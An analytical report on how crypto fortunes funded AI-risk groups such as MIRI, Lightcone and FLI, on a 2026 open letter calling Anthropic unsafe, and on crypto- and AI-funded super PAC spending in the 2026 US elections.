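Lightcone's yearly budget fell from $8 million to $3 million. Vitalik Buterin and Jed McCaleb, another crypto founder, each gave $1 million in 2023 to keep it going. Losing one crypto donor left Lightcone more dependent on three others, including Tallinn, to whom it now effectively owed money.

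While the money lasted, FTX's fund influenced Lightcone's size by encouraging it to expand aggressively. Lightcone bought a hotel in Berkeley for $16.5 million, without direct FTX funding, and spent about $6 million turning it into a conference centre. In 2024, after FTX's support had ended, Lightcone was still paying $1 million a year in interest.

### Did any grantee change its policies?

Nobody has produced evidence that an AI-risk group changed its policy position to get FTX money or because it lost the money. For most grantees, this lack of evidence is only a weak sign that the money had no influence. The Alignment Research Center does technical research and Lightcone runs a forum and a venue, so neither had a detailed legislative programme to change.

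The Center for AI Safety is a better test because it campaigns. In May 2023, six months after the collapse, it published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. TIME's *Dan Hendrycks*, a profile of the center's director, reports that more than 500 prominent academics and industry leaders signed it. Later that year the center registered its first federal lobbyist. Bankman-Fried was awaiting trial by then and could neither reward nor punish the center, so its growing political ambition can't have been meant to please him. His $6.5 million may still have helped pay the staff who organised the statement.

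The collapse did more obvious harm to budgets and reputations. In November 2025, three years after Bankman-Fried's last grant, David Sacks attacked the "Doomer Industrial Complex", relying on research that listed Bankman-Fried among the complex's funders. A group that took his money in good faith has to keep explaining the connection, even if it has paid back every dollar.

### MIRI's crypto gifts

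MIRI's *Our all-time largest donation, and major crypto support from Vitalik Buterin* (2021) reports two large crypto gifts from the spring of 2021. Buterin gave 1,050 ether, worth $4,378,159, after giving more than $1 million in earlier years. An anonymous crypto investor gave 3,001 MKR, a token whose holders vote on how to run MakerDAO, an Ethereum project that issues a digital currency pegged to the dollar. MIRI sold the MKR for $15,592,829, which made the gift the largest it had ever received. The same investor had given it $1.01 million in ether in 2017.

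MIRI sold at a good time, getting about $5,200 for each MKR. By the end of 2022 the price had dropped by roughly 90%, and the tokens would have been worth less than $2 million.

The donor limited how fast MIRI could spend the money. It could use at most $2.5 million in each year from 2021 to 2024, and the rest became available in 2025:

$15,592,829 − 4 × $2,500,000 = $5,592,829

MIRI's *May 2021 Newsletter* (2021) compares the arrangement to a multi-year grant. It was safer for MIRI than an ordinary one because the donor could not cancel later instalments if he changed his mind or lost his fortune. The limit also kept MIRI from spending the money too fast. FTX urged its grantees to expand quickly, whereas this donor made sure that more than a third of the gift would still be there four years later.

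MIRI knows who its anonymous donor is, but a legislator who hears MIRI's case for stopping AI development can't check whether that donor has a financial interest in the result.

### Did the reserves help MIRI turn to advocacy?

From 2000 until about 2022, MIRI mainly did technical research on how to build very capable AI without a catastrophe. It then turned to warning the public about the race to superintelligence (MIRI, 2025). It shifted its priorities in 2023, announced the change in January 2024, and now wants an international agreement to halt progress towards AI smarter than humans. In 2025 its founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, and its president, Nate Soares, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which makes the case to general readers.

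A change like this is difficult for a group that depends on yearly research grants, because it has to tell its funders that the research they paid for will not work in time and then ask them to fund something else. MIRI did not need to do this. MIRI (2024) reports that it had held no formal fundraiser since 2019, thanks to large gifts in 2020 and 2021 and to a reduction in its research plans while it reconsidered its strategy in 2021 and 2022. It still had roughly two years of reserves at the end of 2024.

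The two crypto gifts made up a large part of MIRI's reserves. They totalled almost $20 million, which could have covered between two and a half and nearly four years of work at MIRI's 2019 to 2023 spending of $5.4 million to $7.7 million a year. In 2024, the $2.5 million allowance from the MKR gift equalled 45% of MIRI's projected spending. The final instalment, which arrived in 2025, was enough to cover at least four-fifths of the $6.5 million to $7 million MIRI expected to spend that year as it hired people for communications and policy.

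The other big gift of the period, $7.7 million from Open Philanthropy in 2020, was for two years, so it would have run out in 2022, just as MIRI was losing confidence in its research. The MKR donor restricted when MIRI could spend the money but announced no restriction on its purpose, so MIRI could use the later instalments for advocacy it had not planned when it received the gift.

Still, the money doesn't explain why MIRI changed its mind. Yudkowsky was already publicly despairing in April 2022, when he announced in a half-joking post that MIRI's new strategy was "death with dignity". MIRI's spending was at its lowest that year, and it didn't need money to hold an opinion about halting AI. The reserves probably made the change faster and less painful, since MIRI could use them to pay for new teams before it had to convince outsiders that the new strategy deserved support.

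When MIRI finally asked the public for money, in December 2025, it sought $6 million and raised 57% of that. MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) reports $1.8 million from small donors and $1.6 million in matching money from the Survival and Flourishing Fund. If MIRI had depended on such an appeal in 2023, it might have had to shrink, because interest in AI risk was lower then, though so were its costs.

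The shortfall had ended by June 2026. Moskovitz had given $10 million, about a year and a half of MIRI's spending at the rate planned for 2025, and MIRI had received another large gift. It has therefore moved from relying on crypto reserves towards relying on a fortune made from Facebook. MIRI has tried to choose donors who will tolerate changes of direction. In a comment about the fundraiser, it said it wanted freedom to try unusual things, each with a small chance of success, without having to justify every one exhaustively. Few donors will accept that, so any group that insists on it will depend more heavily on those who do.

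### When token prices fall

Fraud ended Bankman-Fried's giving, but a fall in token prices can also reduce an honest donor's. MEXC's *64 ETH, Shrimp Welfare, and Why Vitalik Is Dead Serious* (2026) reports that Buterin gave 64 ether, worth about $147,000, to an animal welfare fund in May 2026. Comparing this with his gift to MIRI five years earlier gives two prices for one ether:

2021: $4,378,159 / 1,050 ≈ $4,170

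2026: $147,000 / 64 ≈ $2,297

The price of ether had fallen by 45%, so a donor who wanted to give $1 million would have needed 240 ether in 2021 and 435 in 2026. Tallinn's pledge tied his minimum giving to the price of ether, so the minimum would fall with the price.

Price falls matter most to groups with several crypto donors, because those donors become poorer together and so offer little protection against the loss of any one of them. Ether lost about three-quarters of its value in the year before FTX collapsed, so a grantee looking for a replacement donor in November 2022 would have found the other crypto donors poorer too. Fortunes held in stock can also fall sharply, as when Facebook's parent company lost nearly two-thirds of its stock market value in 2022.

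A donor with hundreds of millions of dollars in tokens can also keep up his grants through a crash, but his grantees can't count on it. Buterin and McCaleb rescued Lightcone in 2023, when prices were still far below their peak, and $1 million was a small sum for either of them.

### Refusing money from AI companies

AI fortunes are replacing crypto fortunes as a source of funding for the field, and groups have to decide whose money to accept. The Future of Life Institute refuses donations from large technology companies and from any company trying to build artificial general intelligence. It names Anthropic and SpaceXAI, although SpaceXAI's owner, Elon Musk, was the institute's first large donor. It also refuses government money, so no government it lobbies can threaten to cut its funding.

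FLI can keep these rules because of Buterin's gift. A new group with six months of savings would find that much harder. The rules also do not cover shareholders, so a group could follow them and still come to depend on AI wealth.

### A statement against Anthropic

The new dependence came up in November 2026, just before Anthropic went public. *The MisAnthropic Statement* accused the company of racing to build AI that improves itself while warning that such AI could escape human control, of weakening its safety pledges, and of lobbying for rules that served its own interests. It concluded that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company". The Center for AI Safety announced that it had signed (*Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company*, 2026). Other signatories had little in common. They included Nobel and Turing prize winners, a co-founder of the AI company Hugging Face, and the man behind Beff Jezos,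 a well-known online advocate of accelerating technology (Constantin, *‘Not a safe AI company’*, 2026).

According to Dan Hendrycks, the Center for AI Safety's director, some safety groups backed the statement privately but feared for their future funding. If he is right, the prospect of funding influenced these groups even though the donors may not have given them anything yet. Anthropic's founders and staff have promised to give away large fortunes, and a group that hopes for a share has a reason to avoid calling Anthropic unsafe in the month it goes public.

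The claim is plausible but second-hand. A group that hopes for Anthropic money has no reason to confirm it, and nobody can ask the groups for their side without knowing their names. Someone who tells Hendrycks that he agrees but his funders would object may just be refusing politely. A group could also decline for reasons unrelated to money. It might think the wording is unfair, want to keep talking to Anthropic's researchers, or share Scott Alexander's view that a relatively careful company should stay in the race.

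Hendrycks is also connected to a competitor, Musk's AI company xAI. TIME reports that he took a position there in 2023 after asking Igor Babuschkin, one of its senior staff, how it planned to approach safety. Hendrycks took a salary of one dollar and no shares, so he had little to gain financially from damaging Anthropic. Babuschkin, who has since left to run another AI company, also signed the statement.

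Of the first 21 signatories listed on the statement's website, eleven are academics, many of them tenured or retired, who do not need AI-safety donors to pay their salaries. This is some indirect evidence that signing is easier for people with an independent income, but it could also be because organisers of open letters look for famous professors.

Three of the 21 signatories lead organisations that work on AI risk: Max Tegmark of FLI, Soares of MIRI, and Geoffrey Irving of the research organisation Resolution. All three had some reason to worry about donors, because their organisations had ties to Tallinn or Moskovitz, who were both early investors in Anthropic. Tallinn sits on FLI's board and has funded MIRI, and Moskovitz's money had recently gone to both MIRI and Resolution. All three signed anyway, so support from an Anthropic investor does not always keep a group silent.

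But all three organisations were unusually secure. FLI has an endowment, MIRI had just received $10 million, and Resolution had $160 million from Coefficient Giving. Their leaders could offend a donor without missing next month's payroll. A small policy group with a grant up for renewal in January would have taken a bigger risk by doing so, and could reasonably have been afraid even if no donor intended to punish it.

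To see whether fear of losing funds keeps groups from signing a public statement, a researcher could compare signatures with private agreement. Suppose an anonymous survey covered 20 groups with at least two years of reserves and 20 with a funding renewal due within six months, and ten in each set agreed with the statement. If eight of the ten secure groups had signed but only three of the ten insecure ones, fear of losing funds would be a likely explanation. Recruitment could also explain the difference, because groups with large reserves tend to be older and to have better-known leaders, whom the organisers would have tried harder to recruit.

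Until someone collects such evidence, we can infer very little about a group's opinion of Anthropic from its absence from the list. A legislator could be badly wrong to assume that the missing groups are satisfied with the company, or that they all kept quiet for money.

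## Crypto money in elections over AI regulation

In the 2026 elections to the US Congress, crypto money helped fund both sides of the fight over AI regulation. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, a large investor in crypto, helped launch a network of super PACs that opposes strict AI rules. Chris Larsen, a co-founder of the crypto company Ripple, spent millions to support candidates who favor strict rules. Crypto companies spent far more through their own super PAC, Fairshake, but its purpose was to win favorable crypto laws.

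### How Fairshake worked in 2024

Fairshake registered with the Federal Election Commission (FEC) in 2023, according to FactCheck.org's *Fairshake*. Fairshake passes money to two partner committees, according to Citation Needed's *Networks*, part of technology writer Molly White's spending tracker. Defend American Jobs supports Republicans, and Protect Progress supports Democrats. The three committees spent about $135 million on the 2024 elections. Ripple and the crypto exchange Coinbase were among the largest donors.

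The strategy was to help politicians who favoured crypto and attack those who did not. Transformer's *AI embraces crypto’s dirty politics* reports that many of the advertisements never mentioned crypto, and that one called a candidate a "liar" and a "bully". A Coinbase employee said the point was to hit politicians "where they are most sensitive". In Ohio, Fairshake spent $40 million to defeat Senator Sherrod Brown, who chaired the committee that oversees banking. Its advertisements there were about factory jobs and immigration.

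Fairshake could influence legislators without spending anything on their races. A senator who saw what had happened to Brown had a reason to go easy on crypto before anyone asked her to. This kind of anticipation is as hard to detect in politicians as it is in charities.

### How Leading the Future copied it

Leading the Future launched in August 2025 with more than $100 million. Its founding backers included Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and the investor Joe Lonsdale. Like Fairshake, it has a lead committee that passes money to a Democratic arm, Think Big, and a Republican one, American Mission. It wants a single national framework for AI that would override stricter state laws. The network says it supports regulation, but because Congress has done little to regulate AI, overriding state laws now would leave few binding rules.

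The two networks also share people. Josh Vlasto, Fairshake's spokesman, helps run Leading the Future. Chris Lehane, a Coinbase board member who helped establish Fairshake, is now an OpenAI executive and one of the people behind Leading the Future, according to White's *I’m launching Tech Influence Watch as AI follows crypto into politics*.

Bloomberg Government's *Andreessen, Horowitz Boost AI Super PAC to Over $50 Million* (2026) reports that Andreessen Horowitz's two founders gave $25 million to the AI super PAC Leading the Future, which appeared in the PAC's April filing. The firm invests in both AI and crypto companies, so it would be wrong to call all of this crypto money.

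Some of the network's funding is hard to trace. Leading the Future announced in April 2026 that it and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). But Citation Needed later found only $75.8 million in the filings of the network's three super PACs. The rest may have been pledges, or money held by the network's 501(c)(4), Build American AI, which does not have to name its donors.

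### Who paid for Public First

Public First is the main network on the other side. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman, helped to create it to counter Leading the Future, and it too has separate committees for Democrats and Republicans. Citation Needed describes Anthropic as its chief funder. Carson told Newsday that it had raised $30 million from nongovernmental organisations before Anthropic gave $20 million, which would make the company's share of the first $50 million:

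20 / (30 + 20) = 40%

The two accounts are hard to reconcile because the network's parent group is a 501(c)(4) that does not disclose its donors. Anthropic did announce its $20 million gift, and a spokesman said the company had restricted it to educating the public about AI policy, though money for education can free other money for campaigns. In July 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also gave $1 million of his own money to a super PAC that favours regulation, according to *Anthropic CEO donates $1 million to AI regulation advocate super PAC* (Baeza Garcia, 2026).

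None of Public First's known large donors made their money in crypto. Some of the unnamed organisations may have crypto donors, but there is no public evidence of it. Critics who treat the whole pro-regulation side as a crypto project would have to rely mainly on Larsen, who spent his money through separate committees.

### The race for New York's 12th district

Alex Bores, a member of New York's state assembly, sponsored the RAISE Act, which requires large AI developers to report on their safeguards against catastrophic harm. In November 2025 Leading the Future pledged to keep him out of Congress. It had spent $1.1 million against him by February, when Public First's Democratic arm entered the race with $450,000, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic-Backed Group Jumps Into New York Congressional Race* (2026). By mid-June, the totals in White, in *Issue 106*, were much larger:

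| Network or committee | Main known funders | Spending on Bores |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Andreessen Horowitz, Brockman | $8.15m against |
| Public First | Anthropic, unnamed organisations | Almost $9m for |
| You Can Push Back | Larsen | $1.9m for |

You Can Push Back's federal filing, *Report of Receipts and Disbursements* (2026), confirms that Christian Larsen of Ripple had provided $3,514,412 of the $3,515,912 the committee had raised by 31 May. The form lists him as Ripple's chief executive, but he is its executive chairman. Nearly all of his money came in two gifts, which Follow the Crypto's *Chris Larsen* dates to 10 April ($3 million) and 21 April ($500,000).

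Press accounts said Larsen had pledged about $3.5 million to support Bores, but the committee had reported only $1,899,600 in independent expenditures by the end of May. It spent another $1.04 million on operating costs, including consultants and a field programme, some of which may also have helped Bores.

Larsen said his decision "resulted directly from OpenAI’s threats to make examples of candidates" who wanted regulation. But he was chairman of Ripple, which had helped fund Fairshake when it made examples of candidates in 2024. He also owned shares in Anthropic. Vlasto used such ties to argue that Anthropic and its investors were trying to buy the seat, and Bores's Democratic rivals called him a pawn in a fight between two companies.

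Bores lost the primary on 23 June to Micah Lasher, another assembly member. Citation Needed's *Top races influenced by crypto and AI industry super PAC money* shows that the committees it follows had by then spent $19.2 million supporting Bores and $8.2 million opposing him. Larsen's $1.9 million was about a tenth of the money supporting Bores. Even if his whole $3.5 million had gone to Bores, it would have been less than a fifth.

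The result was a poor test of AI policy, because Lasher had co-sponsored the RAISE Act and supported a moratorium on building data centres. Carson had said before the vote that his side would "win either way". Lasher also had $7.6 million in support from other outside groups by the spring, so Leading the Future can't take all the credit for Bores's defeat.

Nathan Calvin of Encode argued in Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) that the attacks had helped Bores. He said Bores had been polling in single digits before Leading the Future got involved and had come within a few thousand votes of winning. The publicity may explain part of the rise, but so may the $19.2 million in support for Bores. Calvin also had an interest in calling the attacks a failure, because Encode campaigns for AI rules.

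Other candidates' results are better evidence of whether the threat worked. On the day Bores lost, Doug Fiefia won his race for the Utah state Senate. He had resisted White House pressure to drop an AI transparency bill and had openly criticised AI super PACs. One victory in a state race proves little, but politicians deciding whether to sponsor a bill could see that supporting AI rules had not ruined him or Lasher.

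### How often crypto and AI committees spent in the same races

White has also counted the federal races in which both crypto and AI committees spent money, and the total rose quickly during 2026. The middle figure comes from White, in *Tech Influence Watch*.

| Date of count | Races with both | Total spent in those races |
|---|---|---|
| Spring 2026 | 15 | $26.5m |
| By October | 24 | $72.8m |
| Just before the November vote | 32 | $135.9m |

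According to *A crypto and AI money guide to election night* (White, 2026), crypto committees spent on 100 seats and AI committees on 68. Both spent on 32 seats, nearly half of those that attracted AI money. The most common pair was Defend American Jobs and American Mission, the Republican arms of Fairshake and Leading the Future. They both spent in 15 of the 32 shared races and always supported the same candidate.

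White thinks the two networks coordinate, which seems likely given their shared staff. The law bars super PACs from coordinating with candidates but not with one another. Still, two committees that both prefer Republicans who favour light regulation would often choose the same candidates without coordinating. Duong's separate count to late July, in *Big Tech and Crypto Money Is Flooding the Midterm Elections*, also found the networks spending in the same races, though only in "a handful".

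The dollar total can mislead because it includes everything crypto and AI committees spent in a race where both were active, however little one side spent. In Alabama's Republican Senate primary, Fairshake's network spent $12.2 million on Barry Moore. Leading the Future, an AI committee, and Fellowship PAC, another crypto committee, together added $680,000. All of this, nearly $12.9 million, counts as overlapping spending, although AI committees supplied at most 5% of it.

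White's figures come mainly from FEC filings, which committees must make within 24 or 48 hours of buying election advertisements. She explains in *About* that she adds companies and people by hand, and she warns readers to check the original filings. Citation Needed's *Frequently asked questions* acknowledges that deciding whom to include requires judgement. The tracker also leaves out state races and most undisclosed money. White strongly criticizes both industries, but she takes no money from them and publishes her code so others can check her work.

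She sorted committees by what they campaign for, not by where their donors' wealth came from. Her total for AI-focused committees includes You Can Push Back, although almost all of its money came from a crypto fortune. The overlap therefore can't be used to measure how much crypto wealth went into AI politics.

Crypto committees and Public First have sometimes favored the same candidate, but that does not always mean they agree about AI. In Nebraska, Fairshake spent $13.5 million against Dan Osborn, the independent challenger to Senator Pete Ricketts. Public First had spent $263,000 supporting Ricketts in his primary. Crypto committees valued Ricketts for his seat on the Senate Banking Committee, whereas Public First exists to elect supporters of AI rules. Both also supported Rhett Marques, a Republican, in Alabama's 2nd district.

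### What happened in November

Ricketts won and Marques lost. White (2026), in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*, looked at the twelve competitive races that could be assessed by the morning after the election and found that the side with crypto or AI money had lost nine of them. The committees had spent $74.7 million on the losing side and $28.3 million on the winning side. In Ohio, Sherrod Brown returned to the Senate despite $64 million of crypto money spent to stop him.

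Fairshake still claimed a success rate of about 92%. White (2026) reports in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* that it won all 74 contests in which its candidate was a clear or likely favourite, but only 10 of 18 competitive ones. About half of Fairshake's $154.5 million went to candidates who lost. Giving $150,000 to a near-certain winner may buy goodwill, but it doesn't show that the money can decide an election.

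AI committees had a similar problem when they spent almost $4.1 million on Darline Graham, the Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina, who lost. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) quotes Public First calling the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry’s anti-regulatory efforts". But Public First had supported Marques, who also lost.

Larsen did better in Colorado. You Can Push Back spent $977,000 to help Manny Rutinel in the Democratic primary for the 8th district, and he went on to defeat the Republican incumbent, whom Public First had also opposed. You Can Push Back had only $580,000 in cash at the end of May, so it must have raised more to spend that much.

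Democrats won easily across the country, and almost three-quarters of the crypto committees' spending had helped Republicans, so these results do not show that voters rejected crypto or AI money. Republicans with no industry support lost too, and Rutinel probably benefited from the same swing. But the losses make the industries' threats less frightening. *Tech PACs Are Closing In On The Almonds*, a post on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, had predicted that Marc Andreessen's method would probably work again after its success in 2024, and politicians who watched Brown win have less reason to believe that.

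### Business interests and personal convictions

Election spending by crypto donors does not reflect a single interest in AI policy. Fairshake's donors share an interest in crypto law, but safety tests on AI models have little effect on a crypto exchange's business. Andreessen Horowitz funds both networks, and its AI investments explain its support for the second better than its crypto holdings do. Even Sam Bankman-Fried's super PAC campaigned on pandemics rather than AI.

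Andreessen's stated beliefs and his business interests both give him reason to oppose strict AI rules. His 2023 manifesto argued against most attempts to slow technology, and his firm owns stakes in companies that strict rules might slow down. He may well believe what he wrote, but he would probably spend the same way if he did not, so we can't infer from his spending which motive matters more.

Personal conviction is a more likely explanation for Larsen's position than his investment in Anthropic. His spending on Bores could have served Anthropic if the company gained from rules that hurt its rivals, but in December 2026 he asked for measures that would hurt Anthropic too. McCormick (2026), in *Chris Larsen*, reports that he wanted an immediate ban on AI systems that improve themselves, and a halt to training and releasing the most advanced models until federal oversight was in place. "There's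 no time on the clock," he said. An investor trying to protect his shares would be unlikely to ask for that. How much he would lose depends on the size of his stake, and he could have sold shares after Anthropic's listing in November.

Larsen also wants to restrict open-weight models because he fears someone could use AI to make a biological weapon. Vitalik Buterin shares the fear but wants open models widely available, partly for defence. Larsen's position contradicts the crypto-ideology hypothesis, which predicts that both men would protect open models.

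Larsen's other giving suggests that AI is one of several causes he supports. A June 2026 copy of Citation Needed's tracker page *Chris Larsen* lists $8.2 million in federal contributions to 40 committees, 93% of it Democratic. *Ripple Chairman & Democratic Megadonor Chris Larsen Donated $22.5M* (Singh, 2026) gives a much higher total by October. A Democratic donor might have supported Bores in a general election anyway, but would have had less reason to spend millions choosing between Democrats in a safe seat.

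### Why election money differs from a gift to a charity

Larsen gave up the tax deduction he could have taken for a charitable gift, but his money could openly support a candidate. His committee had to report his name to the FEC, so his role is easier to document than Buterin's gift to FLI.

A super PAC's main donor usually has more control than a charity's. Buterin gave tokens to FLI, which later adopted an approach he disliked. Larsen supplied more than 99.9% of You Can Push Back's early money, and White describes the committee as Larsen's own. It had no earlier policy for him to change and no other large donor. Its spending is therefore good evidence of what Larsen wanted, but not of whether gifts to established AI-risk groups changed their positions.

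Larsen's kind of spending may influence politicians instead. Bores sponsored the RAISE Act before Larsen's money arrived, so the money cannot have bought his support for the bill. If he had won, he might still have hesitated to oppose Larsen or Anthropic before his next election. Lasher reached Congress without their help, so his future votes on AI could show how a supporter of the RAISE Act votes when he owes neither of them a favour.
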